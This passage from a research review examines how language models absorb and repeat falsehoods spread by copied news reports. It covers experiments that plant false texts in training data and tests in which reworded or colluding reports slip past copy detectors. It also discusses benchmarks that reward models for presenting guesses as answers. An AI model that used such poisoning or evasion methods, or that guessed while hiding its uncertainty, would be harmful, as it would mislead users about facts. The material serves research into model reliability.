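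Churina and colleagues also asked the questions in Russian, although the false texts were in English. The models gave correct answers less often in Russian too, but they gave unclear answers more often than they repeated the planted falsehood. Asking in another language might therefore reveal some planted claims, but it would not reliably produce the correct answer.

This experiment bears more directly on facts than the one on Chinese state media described earlier, because it measured specific answers rather than how favourable they were. But its training text was even more artificial. It contained only statements about the test items, while a developer would mix any falsehoods with a great deal of other text. The training also sharply lowered scores on a test of everyday reasoning, and later versions of the models sometimes wrote repetitive fragments when asked to justify an answer. The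 percentages show the effect that concentrated repetition can have on models of up to 7 billion weights. A commercial update containing the same number of false texts would probably change far fewer answers.

### Style as a sign of agreement

When equal numbers of texts support two answers, the answer a model favors can depend on how the texts are written. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. They trained Llama 2 7B on five texts of each version, with one version in newspaper style, for example, and the other in the style of a novel. They measured how often the model assigned the newspaper version a higher probability.

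| Comparison | First version came out ahead |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The result was almost the same (64.8% for newspapers over novels) when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and in another family of models the preference grew with model size.

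Li and colleagues suggest that a model treats formal style as a sign that a text agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that gave conflicting accounts of the same people, then added other texts about some of those people. Most of the added texts agreed with the first group, and the model came to favour that group's version even for people the added texts didn't cover. Adding texts that sided with novels nine times out of ten also reversed the model's original preference for newspapers over novels. When the added texts were evenly split, the preference disappeared.

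A model can learn something like a source's reputation, but one based on agreement rather than accuracy. A fake site that copied ordinary news between its inventions might score better than a careful newspaper that often reports what others have missed. Newspaper style is also easy to fake, as the Crabtree article showed. The experiment is limited because Li and colleagues used invented people, further trained a finished model, and did not test their explanation during pretraining. The preferences were also modest. A newspaper's version lost to a novel's more than a third of the time, so a large majority on the other side could well outweigh style.

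### Learned types of author

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models group writers who write alike and tend to be right about similar things. On this account, when a question resembles text from a truthful group, the model answers as that group would. It can therefore give a minority answer on one subject because the writers who hold that view are usually right on other subjects.

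One experiment tested the mechanism in an artificial world of arithmetic. Each symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and named authors used the symbols with different degrees of accuracy. In one version, some authors were reliable about every symbol. A model trained on that text gave the true meaning when it continued a reliable author's text with a symbol that author had never used before. In the other version, each author was right about a different set of symbols. The model still saw the true meaning of every symbol, but it no longer extended an author's reliability to new symbols consistently. To do so, it needed true statements from authors it could recognise as a group.

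Joshi and colleagues further trained Alpaca, a small chat model from 2023, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of its answers that were truthful rose from 39% to 74% on the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts. Training on false answers instead reduced that share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so the improvement did not come just from practice at answering questions.

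Further training on unrelated facts could not have taught the model the right answers to the test questions, so it must already have learned many of them in pretraining. The further training seems to have changed which of its learned answers it gave. But some of the gain may be specific to this test. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers judged the TruthfulQA answers themselves, instead of using an automatic judge, the score rose from 32% to 58%.

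Recognising reliable authors would not help a model get the fire figure right. The forty outlets that printed 12 were ordinary newspapers, which are usually right, so their style and record would make the wrong figure seem more credible.

### What human feedback can repair

Training on human feedback can do for many subjects at once what Joshi and colleagues did with a few hundred answers. If a model has learned both the superstition about broken mirrors and the truth, raters who reward the truth can make the model more likely to give it. Raters do not need to know every answer in advance. The person who answered 94% of the TruthfulQA sample truthfully had internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question. Ordinary raters can probably correct most popular myths, because a reliable published correction is usually easy to find.

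Feedback works much less well when the raters rely on the same texts as the model. In a common form of this training, developers estimate from the raters' choices how much they prefer one answer to another. They then adjust the model towards the preferred answer, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier probabilities. In a simple case with two answers and one particular strength of penalty, the result is

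$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share of raters choosing the answer}}{\text{share choosing the other}}.$$

Suppose a model gives 12 a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, as in the example with 100 texts. The raters search the web and find the same texts, and 80% of them choose 12. The odds rise to $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 1, and the probability of the false figure rises to 94%. If 80% of the raters had read the coroner's finding and chosen 9, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 1.

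This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the raters' choices in place of new evidence. Those choices are new evidence only if the raters have information that the corpus did not already reflect. If they read the same reprints, the training counts the wire story a second time. Hiring more raters or removing careless ones would not help, because a careful rater with only those reprints would also choose 12.

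Feedback of this kind cannot correct some errors, even when the raters are well informed. Joshi and colleagues point out that, if their account is right, a model could not extend its truthfulness to subjects on which its training text contained no true statements. If every text in the corpus gave the death toll as 12, rewarding truthful answers on other subjects would not teach the model that 9 people died. Somebody would have to supply the correct figure, either in a training example or in a document provided when the user asks. Feedback could still teach the model to express doubt, which would be better than confidently answering 12.

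### When familiar associations override the prompt

A model given the right information may still not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. A second set of 500 questions was about everyday choices with a tempting wrong answer. One of the paper's examples of the problem is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

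| Model | Scientists, less reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% wrong | 6.2% wrong | 16.2% wrong |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% wrong | 10.6% wrong | 36.4% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% wrong | 3.2% wrong | 3.6% wrong |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% wrong | 10.3% wrong | 8.8% wrong |

Gemini helped write the questions about scientists, so its low error rate on them may not be comparable with the other models' rates. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. All four models are older than today's leading ones, so the rates may be out of date.

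Ignorance explains only some of the errors. The researchers also asked about the fact that decided each case, with a separate question for each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both questions correctly but did not apply those facts when choosing between the names.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to pretraining frequencies. In their theory, a prompt can activate both a familiar association and the less common one that the question requires, and the more frequent of the two wins. The mathematics supports this only under a strong assumption, which is that the rest of the prompt does not change how plausible each candidate is. In terms of Bayes' rule, this sets the likelihood ratio of the evidence to 1, so the prior has to win. The theorem describes what follows if a model ignores the evidence, but it does not explain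 why a model would do so. (The paper also sketches a version in which the evidence has some limited effect and a large enough difference in frequency still outweighs it.)

The researchers could not measure the frequencies because the companies' training data is not public. As a rough substitute, they compared how famous the scientists were, using the views, length and links of their Wikipedia pages. If fame alone caused the errors, models should have done worse when the wrong candidate was more famous, but every model did better. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The researchers now suggest that the associations are more specific, linking a person to a particular prize or institution, but they have not tested this.

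Their practical result is better supported than the theory. When they put full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The profiles were accurate, and no other documents contradicted them.

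## How models count copied reports when they read sources

When a system retrieves several pages about the fire, the model usually gets them all at once and writes a single answer. No separate step counts the reports or works out who copied whom, so the model can adjust for copying only while it reads. It sees an outlet's name or a date only if the system includes it.

### From several documents to one verdict

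A model usually leans towards some answer before it sees a document. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how a supplied answer changes that leaning. They gave arithmetic problems to nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and recorded how probable each answer was. Then they showed the model an answer, often a wrong one, attributed to a calculator or to the user, and measured the probabilities again. The results roughly fit

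$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{w} \times \text{effect of the supplied text}.$$

Under Bayes' rule $w$ would be 1, but for these models it was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours 9 deaths over 12 by 16 to 1, and $w$ is 0.5. When the model reads a document, those odds shrink to $16^{0.5}$, or 4 to 1, and the document's content then shifts them towards whichever figure it gives. A document that contradicts the model's earlier knowledge therefore counts against that knowledge twice, which may help explain how ten fringe physics papers could override a chatbot's usual answers.

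The order of the documents also matters. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to summarize sets of texts that disagreed, and the models relied more on whichever text came first. In one kind of task, the first text accounted for 69% of the documents' influence on what Llama 3.1 8B wrote. Kawada and Kellis found the opposite in arithmetic, where the later of two messages had more effect, so there is no general rule about which position has more influence.

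Models are often bad at settling conflicts between sources, even when there is little to read. Yang and colleagues tested models on questions where one side was misinformation, with fewer than three pieces of evidence per question on average. GPT-5 did best, with 61.5% correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.6%. Newer models may do better, but a search on a news event can return far more text than this, including dozens of pages that share one origin.

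### How much of the news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common such copies are. They compared the first 2,000 characters of 200,000 randomly sampled English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if at least 60% of the five-word sequences found in either article appeared in both. By this measure, 37,705 articles, or 18.9% of the sample, had a near-copy. These articles formed 12,243 copy chains, averaging about three articles each, and 165 chains included more than ten outlets.

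The true share is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the matching articles for many copies were missing from it. The method also misses anything reworded. When three language models rewrote 200 articles each, the method linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

The researchers also labelled 150 of the linked pairs by hand, with help from an AI assistant. In 27 pairs, the articles shared only boilerplate, such as a login page. Removing common boilerplate eliminated nearly all these false matches and left the 18.9% figure unchanged. Of the 123 real matches, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated pieces. Looking for an agency's name at the top of a story would therefore miss many copies.

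### What three reprints do to a verdict

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies as extra evidence. They invented people and false claims about them, such as "Ta Tasken was born in Lima." They gave four models one or more short reports of each claim, attributed to invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims.

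| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the two. The table therefore does not measure gullibility. It is reasonable to believe a single newspaper about where a stranger was born, so Gemini Flash's 93% is not a mistake in itself. But accepting a claim more often after three identical reports than after one is a mistake, because the two reprints add no evidence. This increase was very large for Llama 3.2 and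 phi4, both small open models.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to answer yes or no, its rise from 64% to 76% was too small to rule out chance. When it could also answer "Unsure", it called 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. The copies therefore affected this model too, but the yes-or-no format hid much of the effect.

Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after reading ten copies of a report than after reading three, and the reason is unclear. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which accepted claims as often when the three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports as when it read the three copies alone.

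The last row shows the results when a note identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story. The note had no effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini Pro rejected every claim, true or false, although it accepted 64% of claims from a single report with no note. A model that counted sources would have treated three reprints like one report. Gemini Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. A plain table listing the same wire-story number beside each outlet had almost the same effect on Gemini Pro. The table also cut Flash's acceptance to 49% and Llama's to 42%, but had no effect on phi4.

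### Repeated text against trusted sources

The reports in that experiment all agreed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied conflicting reports from different kinds of source. They tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Each fact appeared in a small table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They measured how much adding the source names changed the model's probability for one of the two answers, averaged over both orders of presentation.

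The models mostly agreed on a ranking, with government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. The ranking would help in the fire example, where the one report of 9 comes from a coroner and the others from newspapers.

Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways.

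| Evidence for the social media answer | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 percentage points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points |

Every model preferred the social media answer in the first and third arrangements but stayed with the government's answer in the second. A sensible reader would do nearly the reverse, giving some weight to a second user who agrees, since that user may have independent knowledge, and no extra weight to the same user's table printed twice. The models moved five times as far for the reprinted table as for the additional name, so the repeated text accounted for most of the effect.

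Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also gave it a prompt about credibility. When a government table competed with a repeated table that named no source, the effect of repetition fell from 46 points to just under 10, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

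The models in these tests had to answer without reasoning first and had no prior knowledge of the subject. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right choice, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The experiment shows how repetition affects a quick choice between two unfamiliar answers. A model that reasons first may behave differently.

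### Showing the model one report per copy chain

If a model cannot ignore copies, the system can remove them before the model reads the reports. Metales and colleagues tested this by grouping reports into detected copy chains and showing the model only the earliest report from each. They inserted true and false claims into real news articles and had Llama 3.2 or phi4 decide which claims a second model should learn. Each false claim came either from one article that was copied or rewritten at least ten times, or from two colluding outlets that wrote separate articles.

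| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

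The gain against copying is large. Phi4 lost a modest 2.4 percentage points of true claims, but Llama lost ten, because it had been accepting many true claims on the strength of their reprints and stopped when the reprints were removed. Where the liars colluded, Llama did worse than before, since it lost true claims and kept all the false ones. The figures for reprints also somewhat overstate the benefit, because the same detector had already identified the articles carrying those lies as copies. The figures for reworded copies do not have this problem.

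The two Gemini models were tested only in an earlier simulation, where the gains were smaller. Using one report per chain cut the share of copied lies that Gemini Pro accepted from 63% to 47%, and the share that Flash accepted from 75% to 65%. Flash improved least because a single report was already enough for it to accept a lie.

Catching reworded copies required a second detector, since comparing word sequences finds none of them. It relies on the fact that a rewrite changes the sentences but usually keeps the names, dates and numbers, while a reporter who investigates separately tends to bring back new ones. If $E(x)$ is the set of such items in a report, together with its quotations, the novelty of a later report $r$ compared with an earlier report $o$ is

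$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{\text{items in } E(r) \text{ that are not in } E(o)}{\text{all items in } E(r)}.$$

The detector treats $r$ as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented witnesses and figures to its rewrites, the detector caught 74%.

The detector did much worse on the kind of copying journalists do every day. When reporters rewrite a press release, they usually add a local name or a new quotation, and the detector recognised only 11 of 63 such pairs (17%). It would count most of the rest as separate sources. It can't detect colluding outlets at all, because neither copies the other. If a group wrote forty different stories for its forty websites, all giving 12 deaths, the detector would count forty sources.

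The method can also hide corrections. The detector checks which items a report contains but not what the report states about them, so a report that contradicts an earlier one can be classed as a copy of it. Suppose the news agency reissued its story about the fire and changed only the figure, from 12 to 9. If the story contained ten names, dates and numbers, the reissue's novelty would be 0.1. The method would put it in the same chain as the original and show the model the earlier version, which gives 12. Showing the latest version would solve this case, but then anyone could replace a good report by publishing a slightly altered copy.

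Removing copies still works better than counting reports. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied lie. It accepted only a quarter of the true claims, because true stories often have a single source. Requiring two separate chains reduced the share of copied lies accepted to 57%. The detector missed about 8% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was $1 - 0.92^{10} = 0.57$. Each missed copy looks like a new source, so an attacker who sends more copies is more likely to get a lie accepted under this rule.

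### When a second report is worth part of a report

Counting one report per chain is exactly right if the others are pure copies, but many related reports are partly independent. For example, an informant at the fire might tell three reporters the death toll over a bad phone line. Each reporter sometimes mishears, so a second reporter who gives the same number adds some information, but less than a second informant would.

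Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built test questions of this kind, for which they could calculate the correct answer exactly. Each question has two possible answers and two sources, and each source produces three reports. In terms of the fire, suppose the informant is right with probability $a$ and each reporter mishears with probability $e$. If all three reporters say 12, their reports together multiply the odds in favour of 12 by

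$$\frac{a(1-e)^3 + (1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3 + a\,e^3}.$$

The researchers chose $a$ and $e$ so that a single report was always right 65% of the time, as in the earlier calculations about the fire. They varied only the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one reporter is right and whether another is. A dependence of 0.3, for instance, requires an informant who is right about 75% of the time and reporters who mishear about 20% of the time. The formula then gives 2.87 for three reports and 1.86 for one. Since $1.86^{1.70}$ is about 2.87, the three reports are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones.

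| Dependence | Three agreeing reports are worth | They multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 independent reports | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.9 |

At a dependence of 0 the informant is always right and all the errors come from the phone line, so the reports share a source but no mistakes. At 1 the line is perfect and the reporters simply repeat the informant. (The formula for dependent numerical estimates gives similar values in between, 1.88 and 1.36.)

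Shao and colleagues put 2,976 such questions to four models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all with little or no reasoning. The prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The error is the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one, and a positive number in this table means that the instruction increased the error.

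| Model | Change in error at dependence 0 | Change in error at dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.014 | −0.003 |

Opus and Sol had almost no error before they were instructed to use one report from each source, and they followed the instruction perfectly. Suppose both answers start out equally likely and all six reports say 12. At a dependence of 0, the correct probability of 12 is 97.6%, but using one report from each source gives 77.5%, because it discards good evidence. At a dependence of 1, the correct probability is 77.5%, so the instruction changes nothing.

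Haiku normally gave agreeing reports too much weight. When the reports were fully dependent, it treated three of them as worth 2.9 independent reports, although they were worth only one. Instructing it to count each source once corrected this. When the reports were independent, the same instruction made its answers much less accurate.

Luna had the opposite fault, in that it tended to repeat the starting probability given in the prompt and gave too little weight to the reports. At a dependence of 0, the instruction moved its answers somewhat in the right direction, though Luna hardly ever gave the answer the instruction called for. At higher dependence, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

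A gentler note told the models that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It did almost no harm to any of the four models. But at full dependence, where Haiku most needed correction, it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

Opus and Sol gave near-perfect answers when they were told exactly how dependent the reports were, in numbers that no web page supplies. With those numbers, both models came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all 998 questions. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus came that close on 319 questions and Sol on 435. An answer outside that narrow range may still be nearly right, but a reader of real news has to guess how dependent two reports are, and these results don't measure how well models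 do that.

### Several papers from one clinical trial

Many medical research reports are related without being copies. One trial can produce a main paper, a later analysis of some of its patients and a long-term follow-up. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count such papers as one study. One of the claims it used was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first saw the main paper from the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

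When asked which of the two additions came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts. But when the researchers asked it in separate conversations to judge the claim with the later STRIVE analysis added, it wrongly marked that analysis as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened with two other treatments, for asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 handled all 45 cases correctly when the added text was an exact repeat or nothing was added.

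So GPT-5.5 could identify that two papers shared a trial and still fail to use that fact when weighing the evidence. Kawada and Kellis found a starker gap of the same kind in logic puzzles. The twelve models they tested usually rejected invalid solutions when asked to check them, but when given one of those solutions and asked to solve the puzzle, they gave it as their answer 93% to 100% of the time. Asking a model whether two reports are copies is therefore a poor test of whether it will count them correctly.

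Krishna and colleagues then identified the trial behind each paper and told the models to combine evidence by trial. For two further treatments, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four out of five attempts to making it in none, and it still credited the independent trial. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error every time. Ministral 3 8B stopped making it in the one case where its answers were usable.

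These numbers are less certain than they look because the attempts repeat the same questions. The main result for GPT-5.5 is based on only three treatments, and the result for grouping on two. The model's mistake was to call the later STRIVE analysis a second study. That analysis may still contain new findings that deserve some weight, as the second reporter on the bad phone line did, so a system that discarded it would lose information.

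### Why the experiments disagree

Kawada and Kellis also tested repetition, and their result seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues. When they showed a model the same calculator message twice, the repeat had little effect. A different second message supporting the same answer had more effect, though less than it would have had alone. If the two messages were equally strong, the second added roughly 30% to 60% as much as the first.

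The two experiments differed in several ways. One used arithmetic problems, which the model can solve itself, and a calculator that reports the same number twice has obviously done only one calculation. The other, by Schuster and colleagues, asked about invented facts and made the model choose immediately. How a question is posed can change the result even within one model. Llama 3.2 3B followed a table that one user had posted twice, but when Metales and colleagues gave it three identical reports, it accepted none of the false claims if the reports came from one outlet and 71% if the outlets had different names.

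More capable models do better with exact copies, but much of this improvement seems to come from detecting similar wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of claims after three identical reports and 100% after three in different words, although the different wording was no evidence that anyone had checked the claim separately. GPT-5.5 made no errors on exact repeats but failed on differently worded papers from the same trial. Opus and Sol treated paraphrases the same as exact copies, but their prompts identified the report each one came from.

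The most helpful step for strong models is to state where each report came from, but some weaker models hardly use this information. A system built on a model like phi4 should remove copies before the model reads them, because telling it about them achieves little. With a stronger model, it is probably better to keep the reports and label their origins, since telling it to count each source once can make it discard real evidence. But labels can also backfire, as Gemini Pro's blanket rejection shows. Shao and colleagues recommend that developers test their own model with and without an instruction, on questions with known answers, and keep the instruction only if it reduces the error enough to justify using it.

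All of this depends on the labels existing. If the forty outlets had each reworded the wire story and left out the agency's name, even a strong model would have neither matching text nor a stated source to show that the reports came from the same place.

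## What confidence scores and majority votes can reveal

A system that has no record of where its reports came from can still give an answer a confidence score, or put the same question to several models and check whether they agree. Developers use both signals to decide which answers need checking, and the signals catch many errors that a model has invented. They are much worse at catching errors that most of the corpus shares, because a model can give such an error a high confidence score and other models are likely to repeat it.

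### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every figure. To test a model in the same way, researchers ask it many questions with known answers, sort its answers into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share it got right. A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$ out of $N$ in total:

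$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right in } b - \text{average confidence in } b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 60% confidence and gets 100 of them right, and gives 300 answers at 90% confidence and gets 270 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is ten points in the first group and zero in the second. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is 0.04.

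The confidence figure can be the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or a number that it outputs when prompted for one. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining pushes the probabilities towards calibration. If just scaling all the higher probabilities up or down would lower the model's penalty, further training would make that change, so in a well-trained model such scaling can lower the penalty only a little. But this training makes the model match its training text. The proof assumes that the text has no errors, so that matching the text also means matching the facts, which is not the case in the fire example.

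### A calibrated model that is confidently wrong

Suppose the corpus consensus is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a model gives the consensus answer to every question with 90% confidence.

| | Questions | Model's confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus is right | 900 | 90% | 100% |
| Consensus is wrong | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The model's calibration error is zero, yet it is 90% sure of a falsehood on the 100 questions where checking the evidence would have been most useful. The 90% figure is accurate for the whole set, but a user can't use it to tell which answers to distrust.

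The figure is also accurate only for this mix of questions. People tend to ask for a fact-check when a claim is disputed, so far more than one in ten of their requests may concern the 100 questions the model gets wrong. If half did, the model would be right only half the time, but its confidence score would still be 90%.

A separate measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a model whose confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5, no better than chance, for the model in the example. Yibo Hu, in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), measured it for six families of open models on multiple-choice questions, using their stated confidence, their probabilities and their internal activations. The best signal reached between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the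 test. Signals from real models therefore give some information about which answers are wrong, but they would rank many pairs of answers the wrong way round.

### Calibration within groups of questions

A stricter standard requires calibration within each group of questions as well as overall. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are about events of the past day, where the consensus is less reliable.

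| | Questions | Consensus is right on | Confidence with one figure for all | Confidence calibrated by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events of the past day | 200 | 120 | 90% | 60% |
| Everything else | 800 | 780 | 90% | 97.5% |

A user who acts only on answers above 75% now meets 20 false answers instead of 100, but also misses 120 right answers about recent events. The remaining 20 errors are harder to suspect than before, because the model now assigns them 97.5% confidence.

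Splitting the questions further might catch some of those 20, but a group is useful only if the system can assign questions to it without using their answers. It can use a question's date, language and subject, and sometimes the number of copy chains its reports belong to. The most useful group would be the questions on which the consensus is wrong, but nobody can identify those without already knowing the answers. Small groups also make accuracy hard to estimate. Ten yes-or-no features divide questions into 1,024 groups, so 1,000 test questions would leave an average of less than one per group. Even with 25 questions in a group, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

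### Scoring that rewards abstention

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which students do best by guessing whenever they are unsure. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to present guesses as answers. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few honesty tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

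The alternative is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the test announces in advance. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A wrong answer costs one point when $t$ is 0.5, three when it is 0.75 and nine when it is 0.9.

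With $t = 0.75$, the model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer answers all 1,000 questions and scores $900 - 3 \times 100 = 600$. The model calibrated by group abstains on the 200 recent events and scores $780 - 3 \times 20 = 720$. A model that abstained on exactly the 100 errors would score 900. The scoring therefore rewards better knowledge of where the consensus fails, but it doesn't provide that knowledge. Answering everything is sensible given the first model's 90% confidence, since all its answers exceed the threshold, including the 100 shared errors.

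These calculations assume that the answer key is correct. If the test's writers took the answers from the same corpus, all 1,000 consensus answers would count as right. The model would then appear underconfident, and a developer who corrected this would raise its confidence from 90% to 100%. A model that gave the true death toll of the fire would lose three points.

### How often current models guess

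Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall by a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, though it is easy to misread as the share among all questions. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it answers about 18 of the remaining 30 wrong, and the other 12 are partial answers or abstentions.

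The rates differ widely between companies. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

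The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the rule above with $t = 0.5$. Combining the published figures gives the approximate values in the table.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
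| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, although it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. It answers so many more questions correctly than the others that guessing lowers its score only a little when a wrong answer loses one point. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same answers would give Fable about −30 and Argon about +30, though Fable might abstain more often if it were told about that penalty. A company choosing a model for fact-checking could reasonably prefer either one, depending on how much harm a false verdict does.

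Very different models can have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest, at 8%. A low rate also doesn't show that a model abstains when the consensus is false. If 41 reports in its training data wrongly give a death toll of 12, the model has no basis for treating that answer as a guess. Neither the rate nor the net score distinguishes errors copied from the training data from errors the model invented.

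### Voting over repeated answers

Another way to use an unreliable model, suggested by Condorcet's theorem, is to ask it the same question many times and take the majority answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes answers more truthful when there is no way to check them. The study used five open models with 4 to 235 billion weights and four sets of yes-or-no questions. One set had 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The other three had 100 questions each, with one set on general facts, one on common sense and one on events after the models' training.

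Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a system draws its words. The researchers also asked for the model's confidence and for its prediction of how other models would vote, which brought the total to 375,000 responses. They then combined the answers by five rules:

- take the majority answer;
- take the answer with the highest stated confidence;
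- weight each vote by its confidence;
- weight each vote by its predicted popularity;
- take the answer that is more popular than the models predicted.

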